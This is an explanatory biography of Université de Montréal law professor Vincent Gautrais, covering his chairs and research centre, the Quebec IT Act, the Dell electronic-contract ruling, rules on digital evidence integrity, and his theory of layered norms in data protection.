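# Vincent Gautrais: career and work in information technology law

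## Education, posts and teaching

Vincent Gautrais is a professor of law at the Université de Montréal in Quebec, Canada. He works on information technology law: online contracts, digital evidence, intellectual property, personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). He has researched the field since 1992 and writes mostly in French.

Gautrais's work matters to the law of AI because courts and legislatures faced many of the same questions earlier with ordinary computer records. A judge deciding whether to trust the output of an AI system is in much the same position as a judge in 2000 deciding whether to trust a printed email. A bank or hospital that adopts such a system will follow technical standards and its own policies at least as closely as any statute, so somebody has to work out what legal weight those standards and policies have. Gautrais worked on such problems for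 a long time before turning to AI. Quebec is also a good place to study them because it has had a general statute on digital documents since 2001.

### From Rennes to Montréal

Gautrais took a licence (the French first degree) and a master's at the Université de Rennes 1, then three more degrees in law at the Université de Montréal: an LLB, an LLM and a doctorate (LLD). His biographies give no dates for these degrees. According to JusticIA's *Vincent Gautrais*, a biography last updated in October 2019, Bruylant, in Brussels, published his doctoral thesis in 2002 as *Le contrat électronique international* (The International Electronic Contract).

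Before joining the Montréal faculty, Gautrais was a professor in the common law section of the University of Ottawa. Ottawa has separate sections for Canada's two legal traditions: the civil law, which Quebec uses for private matters and which descends largely from French law, and the common law of the other provinces. His degrees were from France and Quebec, so he was teaching outside the tradition in which he had trained. He is also a lawyer of the Barreau du Québec, the provincial bar.

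From 1 June 2005 to 31 May 2015, Gautrais held a chair in security and internet law at the Université de Montréal. On 1 June 2015, he took up the L.R. Wilson Chair in Information Technology and E-Commerce Law at the same faculty.

In the first year of that earlier chair, *Libres propos sur le droit des affaires électroniques* (Free Remarks on Electronic Business Law; Gautrais, 2006) began a survey of the field under the word "revolution", with a first heading on how new the substance of the law was. By October 2008 Gautrais was presenting this as an open question. The Université de Montréal's (2008) programme for a two-day conference lists him as speaking on "Droit des TI – Évolution ou révolution ?" (IT Law: Evolution or Revolution?). The conference asked whether electronic commerce needs a different law, and its announcement, *Is eCommerce Law different?* (Université de Montréal, 2008),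 lists two chairs among the organisers, the Wilson Chair and a chair in "security and electronic business" law. The second was evidently Gautrais's own under its French title, and it offered to cover the admission fee for students.

### The L.R. Wilson Chair

A research chair of this sort is a professorship with an endowment behind it, which pays for events, students and projects. The Université de Montréal opened the Wilson Chair in 2003, and IT Business, a Canadian trade news site, reported at the time that it was believed to be the first in the country on its subject. Lynton R. Wilson, a former chief executive of the telecommunications group BCE who then chaired the board of Nortel Networks, gave $750,000. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault and Quebec's public liquor company gave $250,000 each, the law firm Osler, Harcourt & Hoskin $150,000, and Bell Canada and the businessmen Louis Lagassé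 and André Chagnon $100,000 each. (These gifts come to $1.7 million; IT Business put the total at $1.5 million.)

Pierre Trudel, a media and internet lawyer, was the Chair's first holder and stayed until 2015, as CAN-TECH Law's *Pierre Trudel* confirms. At the launch, Trudel gave examples of the problems the Chair was meant to help with. Patients' information was being sent to hospitals over the internet and reaching the wrong people. A Quebec minister was trying to shut down an English-only commercial website under the province's language laws, while its owner argued that 95 per cent of his sales were in the United States and that Quebec had no jurisdiction in cyberspace. The Chair would give lawyers and judges something to consult when settling such disputes, without taking sides itself.

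The L.R. Wilson Chair's formal remit is broader and a little dated. Its June 2015 statement, *Mission and Objectives*, lists the Chair's aims as studying how existing law adapts to online exchanges, building expertise in contracts, intellectual property, human rights and dispute resolution, and developing strategies for conducting e-commerce successfully. It does not mention AI, though Gautrais has since taken the Chair in that direction.

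A management committee runs the Chair. It approves the budget and the research programme, which a separate scientific committee draws up, and assesses whether the Chair's activities meet its objectives. The dean of law presides. According to the L.R. Wilson Chair's *Management Committee*, the other members are the chairholder and representatives of the university's research directorate, the Centre de recherche en droit public, the Wilson Foundation and the donors. A partner at McCarthy Tétrault represents the donors, and an executive of the telecommunications company Telus represents the research directorate. The Chair's funders, and firms with a business interest in its subject, therefore have a say in approving what it studies. This is common for endowed chairs, and there is no sign that it has biased the research, but it is relevant to readers of work on the regulation of technology companies.

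Much of the Chair's work is organizing events. In February 2016 it held a session, listed on Vincent Gautrais' website, on the collective management of copyright after *Société Radio-Canada c. SODRAC*, a Supreme Court of Canada ruling on what broadcasters owe for the copies they make. In May 2019 Gautrais chaired a session at Montréal's university hospital on using AI systems in mental health care, listed among the events in his *Intelligence artificielle*. That November the Chair and the Fondation Claude Masse invited two speakers, Marc Lacoursière and Ivan Tchotourian, to discuss how technology was changing financial institutions.

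OpenUM is a web platform that hosts the sites of the Chair, the CRDP and Gautrais, among others. The footer of Chaire LexUM's *Équipe*, the staff page of a neighbouring chair in legal information, credits the platform to the Wilson Chair. According to the University of Ottawa's *Florian Martin-Bariteau*, Martin-Bariteau co-founded OpenUM and coordinated both the platform and the Chair while at Montréal, before becoming a law professor at Ottawa.

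Gautrais still held the Chair in 2023. The Chair's committee page, updated in July 2024, also names him, but it may be out of date because it lists a dean who had already left office. No later dated record shows who holds the Chair in 2026.

### The CRDP and the Montreal school

The Chair belongs to the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), a public law research centre that the Université de Montréal founded in 1962 at the request of Paul Gérin-Lajoie, then the minister responsible for education in Quebec. It is the university's oldest research centre and perhaps the oldest in law in Canada, according to Slaw's *The Centre de Recherche en Droit Public Celebrates Its 50th Birthday* (2012). In the 1960s its researchers took part in DATUM, one of the first Canadian systems for searching legal texts automatically. At the Wilson Chair's launch, the dean, Jacques Frémont, described the faculty's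 path as "beginning with communications law then artificial intelligence law and now Internet law". AI was therefore a topic there well before 2003.

The "Montreal school" came out of the same centre. In the 1980s the sociologist Guy Rocher and the jurist Andrée Lajoie studied what they termed inter-normativity, or how the rules of the state interact with other rules people live by, such as those of a profession or workplace. Colleagues at McGill University joined them, followed around 2000 by colleagues at Université Laval. Their shared premise was legal pluralism, the view that a society has several sources of binding rules. They set it against legal positivism, which in its simplest form holds that law is what the competent authorities of the state have enacted. When the faculty gave Rocher its medal in January 2019, Sénéchal (2019) expressed the school's ambition in the title of the speech,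 *Observer ‘le droit autrement’ pour connaître la société différemment* (to observe "law otherwise" in order to know society differently).

When a hospital nurse emails a patient's file, the statute requires reasonable protection of the file, a technical standard describes what encryption counts as good practice, and the hospital's own policy specifies which button to press. A positivist can fairly argue that only the statute is law, and that a judge will consider the standard and the policy only if the statute leaves room for them. A pluralist would answer that the nurse has probably read only the policy, and that a statute containing a word like "reasonable" always leaves room for the other two.

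This view suits someone who studies technology, where engineers and companies write many of the working rules. Gautrais edited a collective volume by seventeen members of the research group that the CRDP ran with McGill and Laval, and wrote its opening text, "Présentation de l'École de Montréal" (Introducing the Montreal School). In its annual report for 2023, the CRDP cites him for the view that it is promising, even indispensable, for law to take in technical, community and individual norms. He adds that lawyers should do this without complacency, because the spread of "soft law" (rules without formal legal force) sometimes leads to abuses. The warning deserves as much weight as the endorsement, because a company that writes its own rules may write them to suit itself.

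The CRDP now formally includes McGill and Laval, and in 2023 it had 41 principal researchers from twelve disciplines and another 45 collaborators. Gautrais is one of several people who worked there as students and returned as professors. He later became its director. His published biographies give no start date, but he held the post by October 2019 and left it in 2022, the year the centre changed its statutes and turned sixty. In that year's *Revue Thémis*, the faculty's law journal, he tried to define what the centre is.

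Nicolas Vermeys succeeded him as director and described 2023 as his own first full year in the post. Several profiles are out of date. The L.R. Wilson Chair's *Équipe* still lists Gautrais as director, whereas the Centre of Genomics and Policy's *Vincent Gautrais*, a later version of the same text, calls him a researcher at the CRDP. He also kept a seat on its scientific council.

### Teaching and editing

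Gautrais's biographies describe his classroom teaching only as "several courses in information technology law and business law". The CRDP lists ten doctoral students and three master's students under his supervision for 2023. Four of the eight doctoral projects with a stated subject concern proof or record-keeping: technological evidence, digital evidence and blockchain, the documentation of technology, and the auditing of privacy documents. The others deal with financial technology, digital labour law, the principle that an AI system's decisions should be explainable, and online consumption in the West African Economic and Monetary Union. Ledy Rivas Zannou defended the thesis on online consumption in February 2024 after about seven years, during which Zannou also represented students on the CRDP's governing board.

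Gautrais has published with some of these students. He and Mustapha Mekki of Paris jointly supervise Henri Laville's thesis on technological evidence, and in 2023 Gautrais and Laville published a chapter on the governance of personal data. In the same year Gautrais, Anne Tchiniaev and Émilie Guiraud produced a 48-page guide to the responsible use of data in AI. They produced the guide for OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory on the social effects of AI. Gautrais also worked on a law reform report that year.

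Gautrais has written for the *Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle*, a Quebec journal of intellectual property law, and edited its spring 2023 issue with Andrée-Anne Perras-Fortin. He is also credited with a winter–spring issue in 2024. One of his articles, from 2023, reviews the previous year's court decisions on electronic commerce. Another, written with Georges Azzaria of Laval, reflects on the footnotes of the intellectual property lawyer Laurent Carrière. In November 2018 he chaired a conference on law and AI under the journal's name, and he published an article on the "normative ecology" of disruptive technologies in that year's volume.

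Consumer law follows a similar route from event to publication. In November 2015, a few months into the Wilson Chair, he took part in a conference in Montréal on whether the law protects digital consumers well enough to earn their trust. The following year, as the website of Vincent Gautrais records, he and Pierre-Claude Lafond edited a book with the same title, *Le consommateur numérique : une protection à la hauteur de la confiance ?*

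### The Quebec IT Act

Nearly all of this work, from the theses on evidence to the books on contract, involves Quebec's Act to establish a legal framework for information technology (LCCJTI in French, or the "Quebec IT Act" for short). The legislature adopted it in June 2001, and it came into force that November. Its purposes are to make communication by document legally secure whatever the medium, to keep legal rules coherent as technologies change, to give documents that do the same job the same legal value, to let people link themselves to a document by a signature or other means, and to encourage common technical standards. The Act defines a document as information carried by a medium, provided that the information is delimited, structured and intelligible as words, sounds or images. The medium can be paper or a hard disk, so a handwritten lease, a voicemail and a scanned invoice are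 all documents in the same sense. The Act therefore covers more than computers, though its title might suggest otherwise. Because it separates information from its medium, it makes it possible to ask whether a text that has moved from paper to a server, or from one server to another, is still legally the same text.

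## Electronic contracts, evidence and technological neutrality

### The thesis and the 2002 volume

Gautrais had begun working on this problem several years before the Act existed, starting with contracts. By the mid-1990s companies were trading through electronic data interchange, in which one firm's computer sends an order to another's in a pre-agreed format, often with nobody reading it. Gautrais (1996), in *Une approche théorique des contrats*, argued that this practice called for a revision of the general theory of contract. He built on the work of the American scholar Ian Macneil, who treated a contract as a continuing relationship more than a single exchange of promises. This view suits electronic data interchange because the parties agree once on how they will deal with each other, then exchange thousands of orders under that agreement.

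The doctoral thesis, *Le contrat électronique international*, examined what makes an agreement binding when there is no paper, no handwritten signature and no single country whose law obviously governs it. Gautrais restated parts of his answer in later articles. In his view, a contract is not invalid merely because a machine concluded it or because it is not on paper. He compares the computer to a slave in antiquity, who could make certain bargains for a master without having legal capacity. But he argued that online contracts need more form than paper ones, because people have had centuries to develop habits for reading and signing paper and have no such habits on a screen. At the time, legislatures were mostly removing formalities to help electronic commerce. The form he had in mind is "indirect", meaning that a contract without it is still valid but the parties can be less sure of their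 legal position.

For electronic contracts not tied to any one country, Gautrais looked to trade usages, the practices that merchants treat as binding wherever they are. Judges traditionally recognise a usage if it is old, frequent, uniform or general. A computer security standard may be none of these and still guide a whole industry, so Gautrais would ask how people arrived at the standard and whether they follow it. He admits that these criteria could be as vague as the old ones.

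In the same year he edited *Droit du commerce électronique* (Electronic Commerce Law), a 709-page book by sixteen co-authors. Gervais (2003) reviewed it at length in *Commerce électronique*. Gervais liked its plan, which follows a business's relations with its clients, partners, consumers, third parties and the state, but found the eighteen chapters uneven, with many descriptive and perhaps too few critical. He also observed that several contributors, who had treated "cyberspace" as a separate place in a 1997 book, now treated electronic commerce as ordinary commerce with some harder problems.

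Gervais called Gautrais's chapter on consumers excellent. In it, Gautrais warned that although online shoppers have the same rights as other shoppers, those rights are less useful because a seller outside Quebec can easily hide. He criticised consumer associations for failing to adapt to globalisation and put some hope in trust seals and private standards, though Gervais noted that their benefits were still only potential.

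### Functional equivalence and technological neutrality

Older statutes often use words like "writing", "signature" and "original", and rewriting them all would take years. Functional equivalence, an approach developed by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), avoids this by accepting any medium that serves the purpose behind a paper requirement. The approach is easy to apply to signatures because Quebec's Civil Code already defined a signature as a person's name, or a mark that the person regularly uses, placed on a document to show consent, without requiring ink.

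Under UNCITRAL's 1996 model law, an electronic message counts as writing if people can consult it later. Gautrais objected in 2006 that this covers only one of writing's two main functions, preserving proof, which an email that can be reopened does well enough. The other is to make people stop and notice what they are agreeing to. His example was the arbitration clause, by which a person gives up the right to go to court. UNCITRAL's 1985 model law required such clauses to be in writing, mainly, he thought, so that signatories would understand what they were giving up. Being able to reread the clause later does not serve that purpose. Quebec's test has the same gap because it requires only integrity, meaning that the information is complete and unaltered, and a person can agree to an unaltered contract without reading it.

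Technological neutrality concerns the wording of laws. A neutral law sets out rights and duties without favouring paper over electronic documents, or one electronic technique over another. Neutrality differs from functional equivalence, although lawyers often treat them as the same and Gautrais himself described functional equivalence as the way neutrality takes concrete form. For example, a statute that obliges landlords to keep a record of each rent payment is neutral and plainly covers a spreadsheet. If the statute instead requires a "written receipt", a judge needs functional equivalence to decide whether a text message qualifies.

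People also use "neutrality" for a much bolder claim, that the law should judge a document by its content alone, whatever the medium. In *Le vouloir électronique selon l'affaire Dell Computer* (2007), Gautrais accepts neutrality as a drafting technique but calls this bolder version "assurément fausse" (certainly false). He argues that technology itself is not neutral, because a medium affects how people read and what they notice. A judge who ignores the medium therefore ignores some of the facts. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Neutralité technologique* (2012), whose subtitle refers to both the drafting and the interpretation of laws.

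The Quebec legislature combined the two versions in article 2 of the Act. The article lets people use the medium of their choice, which is a drafting rule, and adds that media are interchangeable, which Gautrais reads as a value judgement. Practising lawyers seem to have accepted the bolder version. In a guide to technological documents, the Barreau de Montréal (2017) tells them that all media are equal in law and that they need not consider the medium when assessing a document's legal value, provided the document keeps its integrity. That condition restores much of the need to consider the medium, because checking integrity usually involves looking at the medium.

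Gautrais also questioned how much the law had needed the principle. He wrote in 2006 that, outside a few formalist jurisdictions such as France, courts had mostly accepted new technologies without being told to. Ontario's Court of Appeal was encouraging their use for sending documents as early as 1989.

### Consent by hyperlink: the Dell case

The Supreme Court of Canada case *Dell Computer Corp. c. Union des consommateurs* (2007) arose from a pricing error. On Friday 4 April 2003, Dell's English-language Canadian website listed two handheld computers at $89 and $118 instead of $379 and $549. Dell blocked the order pages the next day, but people could still reach them through a deep link, an address that leads straight to an inner page. Dell normally sold about three of these computers in a weekend. *Dell Case Sets Standard For Online Contracts* (Geist, 2007) reports that 354 Quebec consumers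 ordered 509 that weekend. Dell refused to honour the prices, and one of the buyers, Olivier Dumoulin, sought a class action with the Union des consommateurs, a consumer group.

Dell answered that its terms of sale, which were on a separate page behind a hyperlink, required disputes to go to arbitration. Under article 1435 of the Civil Code, a merchant generally cannot rely on an "external clause", one that the contract refers to but that is in another document, unless it expressly brought the clause to the consumer's attention. Quebec's Court of Appeal decided that Dell's clause was external and that Dell had not done this.

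The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The majority reasoned that physical separation is a sensible test for paper, but that a single web document may run over several linked pages. They therefore asked whether the clause was reasonably accessible. Applying functional equivalence, they held that a clause must be no harder to reach on screen than on paper. Every page the consumer visited had a highlighted link to the terms, and clicking it was no harder than turning over the first page of a paper contract. The clause was therefore not external, and Dumoulin had to go to an arbitrator. A clause with no link, or one that took complicated steps to find, would have failed the test. Three of the nine judges dissented over the jurisdiction of Quebec's courts, but they too accepted the hyperlink. Quebec had meanwhile banned compulsory arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, but the ban came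 too late to apply to Dumoulin's case.

Gautrais's commentary on the ruling has "dommage!" (a pity!) in its title. I think the legal part of it is the strongest.

Article 1435 does not mention accessibility. The judges took the idea from legal scholars. Didier Lluelles and Benoît Moore, whose textbook was one of the judges' main authorities, treat accessibility as one condition among several when discussing ordinary contracts. In their next passage, on consumer contracts, they explain that accessibility alone is not enough. Gautrais adds that a merchant can now avoid the stricter rule simply by inserting a link, so article 1435 has almost no effect online.

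He also disputes the comparison with the back of a page, because a paper contract that refers to a missing document gives the reader too little information, while a website gives too much. Dell's site had sixteen legal documents and dozens of links, and nothing identified the one at issue as a contract. The Court of Appeal had found that Dell used small type at the foot of the page to avoid distracting buyers from the purchase.

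His evidence about reading habits is weaker. He cites a survey of 92 people by the American law professor Robert Hillman, in which 4 per cent said they read online contracts, and concedes that the sample is small. A larger problem is that his argument depends on people reading paper contracts more carefully than online ones, but the survey figures he gives cover only online contracts. Another author he cites thought readers would rather take the risk than read the terms, whether on paper or online.

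Gautrais would have judges assess the process by which a merchant leads the consumer to the terms, instead of the terms' accessibility. They would consider how clear the link is, how readable the document is, what effort the merchant made, and who gains from putting the terms on another page. In a simple consumer sale, he thinks, only the merchant gains. When he looked at Dell's site again after the ruling, it had a red symbol beside the link, a two-line summary that mentioned the arbitration clause, and a box to tick, so a better process was evidently easy to provide. Gautrais and the Court both reasoned from function but disagreed about which function mattered. His proposal follows from his 2006 work on writing as a formality. If a formality exists to make people aware of what they are giving up, easy access is not equivalent to it.

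Gautrais acknowledged that the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence that the clause was hard to find or read, and that they had lost nothing except a bargain. He also accepted that Quebec's amended consumer law limited the damage by requiring merchants selling at a distance to present key information prominently and bring it expressly to the buyer's attention. His own forecast had been too hopeful. In 2006 he had written that almost all lawyers now regarded a mere link at the bottom of a page as insufficient for consent to the terms.

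### Where the principles run into trouble

Public-key infrastructure is difficult to fit into a technologically neutral statute. The signer holds a private key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a third party issues a certificate that ties the public key to a named person. In the 2002 volume, Gautrais criticised several American states for favouring this technology in their laws. Gervais noted that several observers already considered it obsolete by then.

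The Quebec Act does not require anyone to use digital signatures, but it contains detailed rules on certificates, including a presumption about their use by the holder. These rules seem at odds with its promise not to single out a technology. The usual defence is that a law may describe one technique and leave the others open. A 1999 European directive did this by allowing many kinds of signature to be valid while giving a presumption of validity to those that met stricter technical conditions. Gautrais approved because this arrangement guided people without restricting their choices. Still, a presumption is an advantage in a lawsuit, and a company choosing between two products will take it into account, so such a law favours some technologies even though it permits others. Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys (2023), in *LCCJTI+*, a report for Quebec's justice ministry, describe a general retreat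 from promoting digital signatures and a move towards a more "agnostic" approach.

Gervais had the opposite worry, that a neutral law would also govern technologies not yet invented and might hold one back for reasons its drafters could not have foreseen.

Functional equivalence is hard to apply to online platforms because a marketplace that hosts millions of sellers, ranks them by algorithm and can remove any of them has no paper counterpart. A publisher is perhaps the closest, but Gautrais and colleagues reject the comparison, though they point out that platforms are in a position to know the risks and reduce them. The Act's liability rules depend on how much control an intermediary has. In 2001, this made for a fairly clear division between those who supplied content and those who stored or carried it. Platforms now have a great deal of control over what their users do, and the same user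 may be a consumer in one transaction and a seller in the next. The Act's neutral wording still works reasonably well because a judge can ask how much control a platform has, but there is no paper precedent for deciding how much a platform with that control ought to do.

### Proving that a document is intact

Most disputes over electronic documents are about evidence. LexisNexis published Gautrais's book on the subject, *Preuve technologique* (Technological Evidence), in 2014, according to *Publications Vincent Gautrais*, and a second edition followed in 2018. Integrity is the central test in this area of Quebec law. Under article 5 of the Act, a document whose integrity is assured has the same legal value on paper as on any other medium. Under article 6, integrity is assured when it is possible to verify that the information is complete and unaltered, and the medium keeps the information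 stable from creation to archiving or destruction. In 2006, Gautrais complained that in the few decisions that mentioned the Act, judges tended to admit or refuse electronic documents without referring to integrity.

The main dispute is over article 7, which the Civil Code repeats as article 2840. Under this article, nobody has to prove that a document's medium, or the systems used to communicate it, can preserve its integrity, unless the opponent establishes on the balance of probabilities that the document's integrity has been affected. On the broad reading, the law presumes that the whole document is intact, and the opponent must show otherwise. The article's closing words support this reading because they refer to the integrity of the document, not of the medium. On the narrow reading, which Gautrais defended in 2006, the law presumes only that the technology works, and the person relying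 on the document must still prove that its information is intact. He argued that a broader presumption would have overturned the basic rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it.

Suppose a supplier sues over an email in which a customer agreed to pay $12,000. On the narrow reading, the supplier does not need an engineer to testify that the mail server and hard disk were reliable, just as someone who produces a paper letter does not have to explain how it was filed. But if the customer says the original figure was $2,000, the supplier has to show that the text is unaltered, perhaps from the metadata (the technical record of when and how the message travelled) or the customer's own copy. Proving the email's integrity does not prove that the customer wrote it.

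A screenshot of the same email is weaker evidence. The image file may be unchanged since the supplier saved it, and the presumption about the medium helps show that. But the image omits most of the email's metadata and may also omit the line below the crop. The supplier would do well to produce the email itself, or a witness who saw it on the screen.

Gautrais saw a practical weakness in his own reading. Information and its medium are so closely tied that people will try to prove the information is accurate by showing that the medium is reliable. If a bank shows that its records system is secure, it has also given strong evidence that a given record is accurate, which makes it hard to separate what the law presumes from what the bank must prove.

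### *Benisty v. Kloda*

The Quebec Court of Appeal addressed the question in 2018, in a case about cassette tapes. Charles Benisty was suing Samuel Kloda and the brokerage CIBC Wood Gundy over errors he said Kloda had made in handling financial transactions (Rochette, 2018, *Impact of technology on the practice of law*). His evidence was essentially recordings of his telephone calls with Kloda. According to the law firm Langlois, the trial judge treated the cassettes as physical evidence not covered by the Act, and found that Benisty had not proved them authentic. Benisty argued on appeal that they were technological documents, so the law presumed them authentic and Kloda had to prove otherwise.

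Gautrais's view on classification prevailed. According to the law firm Lavery, the Court of Appeal held that the Act's category of technological documents covers every medium except paper and its physical equivalents. An article of the Civil Code seems to treat magnetic tape as separate, but the judges preferred the Act because it was more recent and more detailed.

This helped Benisty little, because the Court then took the narrow view of the presumption, under which it covers the medium's capacity to preserve a document but not the content. Lavery explains that a party producing a document without metadata or convincing documentation to show its integrity must prove its authenticity separately. An ordinary audio cassette has no such metadata. Gautrais had argued for this result twelve years earlier, and it makes good sense for tapes, which anyone with two cassette players could edit.

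Gautrais still thought the text was not clear enough after the ruling. *Étude juridique sur la Loi concernant le cadre juridique des technologies* (Gautrais, 2020), a study for the justice ministry, drew on 75 completed questionnaires and about fifteen meetings with lawyers, judges and others. Its 36 proposals included asking the legislature to rewrite article 7 and clarify its connection with article 262 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs how a party challenges a document's integrity. He also wanted the legislature to define "magnetic" technology, reassess article 5 and simplify the article on originals. He thought the Act had aged well and that most of its hundred or so articles could stay as they were.

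Rewriting article 7 would not address documents forged from the start, because integrity concerns what happens to a document after someone creates it. A fabricated recording that nobody has since altered passes the test. Gautrais and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Act's drafters had considered copying, and that the ease of faking now casts doubt on the old ranking of originals above copies. For a judge faced with a convincing fake, the useful evidence is about where the recording came from and who made it.

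## Layers of rules and the protection of personal data

Much of Gautrais's work since 2015 deals with how the documents that organizations write about their own practices became so important, and who checks them. A company that wants a judge to trust its records will often present such documents in court, such as a retention policy, an access log or a description of its backup system. Employees also follow these policies every day, as a nurse follows a hospital's policy.

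Gautrais sorts the rules that govern technology into three layers. Formal norms come from the state and include statutes and court decisions. Informal norms come from a community or an industry and include technical standards, codes of conduct and guidelines. Internal norms, which Gautrais usually calls "individual" norms, are those an organisation writes for itself, such as a security policy. In *Approches culturelles du droit du numérique* (Cultural Approaches to Digital Law), a lecture on 31 October 2023, Gautrais (2023) pictured the layers as a mille-feuille, the French pastry. Lawyers traditionally picture a pyramid, after the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in which each rule draws its validity from the one above. Gautrais thinks the pyramid has reached its limits because it leaves out norms that do not come from the state.

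### Double delegation

Gautrais calls the way these layers connect "double delegation". The legislature states a broad duty, for instance that a business must keep personal data reasonably secure, and first delegates the detail to whoever writes the relevant standards, guidelines or "best practices". These standards usually leave much open too, so the detail is then delegated to each organisation, which is asked to assess its own situation, choose suitable measures and keep a written record, such as an audit, a certification or an impact assessment.

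In *Introduction*, the opening text of a dictionary of norms, Gautrais (2024) finds the same process in environmental, financial and accounting law. He writes that it used to be occasional and is now normal. He cites as an example section 23 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, which deals with anonymisation.

A bicycle shop in Montréal might want to keep ten years of online sales records to predict demand, though it no longer needs to know who the customers were. The act allows this if the shop anonymises the records. Deleting the names is not enough. If only one person in a postal code bought a cargo bike in March 2021, a neighbour could work out who it was.

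The act refers the shop to best practices for the method. These might suggest replacing postal codes with districts and exact dates with years, then removing any combination of details that too few customers share. The owner still has to decide how many is too few. Choosing five rather than twenty keeps more useful detail but protects customers less. The owner files a record of the number, the reason for it and the result of any attempt to re-identify people. If a customer complains three years later, the regulator will probably start by asking for that record.

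No legislator chose five or twenty, though Quebec's 2024 regulation on anonymisation narrows the shop's choice. The shop has interpreted the statute, applied the standard and written the main evidence of its own compliance. In their 2018 text *L'explosion documentaire* (The Documentary Explosion), Gautrais and Papineau call internal norms the new "centre de gravité normatif" (normative centre of gravity). The text appeared in a collection that Gautrais edited under the punning title *Normes énormes* (Enormous Norms).

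Legislatures have reasons for working this way. Technical rules change fast, require specialist knowledge and apply across borders, and Gautrais thinks these features have always led communities to make their own rules. A statute that fixed the number at ten might suit a bicycle shop but not a hospital. The firm also knows its own data best. A judge can hold a firm to its written policy, whereas a firm with no policy can invent an explanation afterwards.

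Gautrais thinks the common contrast between a self-regulating America and a Europe that prefers hard law is overdrawn, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also relies on codes of conduct and certification. In his view, the law is softening in two ways: new soft rules compete with statutes, and the statutes themselves leave their main obligations to soft rules.

The vocabulary is also confused. Statutes refer to standards, directives, guidelines and best practices, often with no explanation of why they use one term over another. Gautrais started the dictionary in 2023 to clarify these terms. It was to have more than fifty entries, some by economists, philosophers and sociologists, and about ten were ready by June 2024.

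### Who checks the firm's documents

Gautrais set out the problem of oversight in "The Normative Ecology of Disruptive Technology", a chapter on companies such as Uber and Airbnb in *Law and the "Sharing Economy"* (McKee, Makela and Scassa, eds., 2018). He disagreed with the many people who thought these companies operated in a legal vacuum, and the cases he collected support him. In Quebec, landlords could use an existing article of the Civil Code against tenants who sublet through Airbnb without consent. Courts in California, London and Switzerland looked past contracts that described Uber's drivers as independent contractors.

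State law constrained the companies' internal rules much less. Gautrais counts algorithms among these rules because they direct people's conduct much as a written policy does. Uber raised prices at busy times and sent drivers messages encouraging them to work particular hours, based on forecasts that were not always reliable. It also rated drivers by a method they could not properly examine. Human rights law already prohibits discrimination by such a system, but an outsider is unlikely to detect it. Gautrais observed that problems usually came to light by accident, through an inquest or a leak from a former employee.

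Gautrais considered three ways of checking internal norms and found weaknesses in all of them. The most common is the audit. He drew on Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* describes how auditing spread, and noted that auditors themselves speak of providing "comfort" more than evidence. He also cited Facebook's 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, in which the company agreed to be audited. In 2019, the Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the resulting order.

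Another option is to test the software for bias, or to keep an unaltered copy of it for later inspection. But a certification body generally runs the tests, so a private organisation does a job that the state would normally do. Judges could also examine internal norms directly, though this is technically difficult because they depend on expert witnesses and on standards that few lawyers have read.

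Anyone can read a statute for free, but reading a standard can cost money. Gautrais paid 150 Swiss francs for a set from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The bicycle shop can probably afford that, but a customer checking whether the shop followed the standard would also have to pay, and then persuade the shop to show its internal documents.

### Economic value, weak institutions and borrowed rules

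In the 2023 lecture, Gautrais extended the criticism to the values behind the rules, arguing that digital regulation treats the economy as the supreme value. He classed even the GDPR as neoliberal regulation. That label seems too strong for a law that gives individuals enforceable rights against companies.

Gautrais's earlier article *Proposition de Règlement général sur la protection des données* (Proposal for a General Data Protection Regulation), published in 2014, contains better evidence. It cites the jurist François Rigaux for the view that legislatures adopted data protection laws because data had to circulate. The title of Europe's 1995 directive mentions the free movement of data as well as the protection of individuals. Commerce was therefore one of the purposes from the start, which supports Gautrais's suspicion but makes it harder to blame a recent change.

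Gautrais also sees institutions weakening. One of his examples is blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that people can deal with each other without a bank or notary. He quotes the French jurist Alain Supiot, who argues that removing the neutral third party leaves each person "free" to consent to the will of the stronger. #MeToo is a more sympathetic example. People turned to social media when courts seemed slow or closed to them, but online accusations don't go through any of a court's procedures. Gautrais would reform the courts and give the online movement more structure.

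Finally, he complains that rules spread between countries with little regard for legal culture, both from richer countries to poorer ones and among rich countries. The 2014 article illustrates how much culture matters. When a website called note2be let French pupils rate their teachers in 2008, courts, the privacy regulator, ministers and unions all condemned it, and the site practically disappeared. Similar sites flourished in North America, although the definition of personal information there was almost identical to the French one.

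This case supports Gautrais's point that copying a text does not bring over the culture behind it. It also suggests that copying laws may reduce differences less than he fears, because judges and regulators still interpret the same words in their own way. The lecture cites a 2020 finding by Canada's federal privacy commissioner, about a site that rated health practitioners, as an example of growing uniformity. But the finding's title refers to the site's practice of charging to remove ratings, which is a narrower issue than whether people may post ratings at all.

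### Adding structure

Gautrais argues that if the law is going to rely on informal norms such as technical standards, their drafting needs more structure to compensate for the lack of the checks that apply to legislation. A parliament debates its bills in public, and members who vote for a bad one can lose their seats. A committee that writes a technical standard has neither check, and industry is usually over-represented on it. The idea comes from his earlier work on contracts, where he wanted a better process to make up for the loss of paper.

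In the lecture he proposed to "collectivise" both technical standards and internal norms, and mentioned regulatory sandboxes as one method. For the bicycle shop, a collective standard might be a short guide to anonymising sales records, written by retailers, a consumer group and the privacy regulator. The shop would still write its own document, but the guide could set a minimum of ten customers per combination and require any shop that goes lower to publish its reasons.

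Collective work on internal norms is harder to imagine, because firms regard these documents as internal matters. One possibility is a standard template, such as OBVIA's *Modèle d'évaluation des facteurs relatifs à la circulation des données* (Model for Assessing Factors in the Circulation of Data, 2024), which Gautrais helped to produce. A template makes it easier to compare different firms' answers, though each firm still supplies its own.

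### The limits of consent

Privacy law has long relied on individual consent. Gautrais argued in 2014 that consent began as a way for people to control information about themselves, but that companies had turned it into a way to get permission for almost anything. He described this as a slide from consent as "protection" to consent as "permission". He noted that Facebook and Google were happy to talk about user control because they could use the data as long as the user had agreed.

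The reading problem is the same as with online contracts, but Gautrais thinks the threshold should be higher for personal data because it is closely connected to a person's fundamental rights. A person should also be able to withdraw consent to data use later, which a buyer cannot normally do after a sale.

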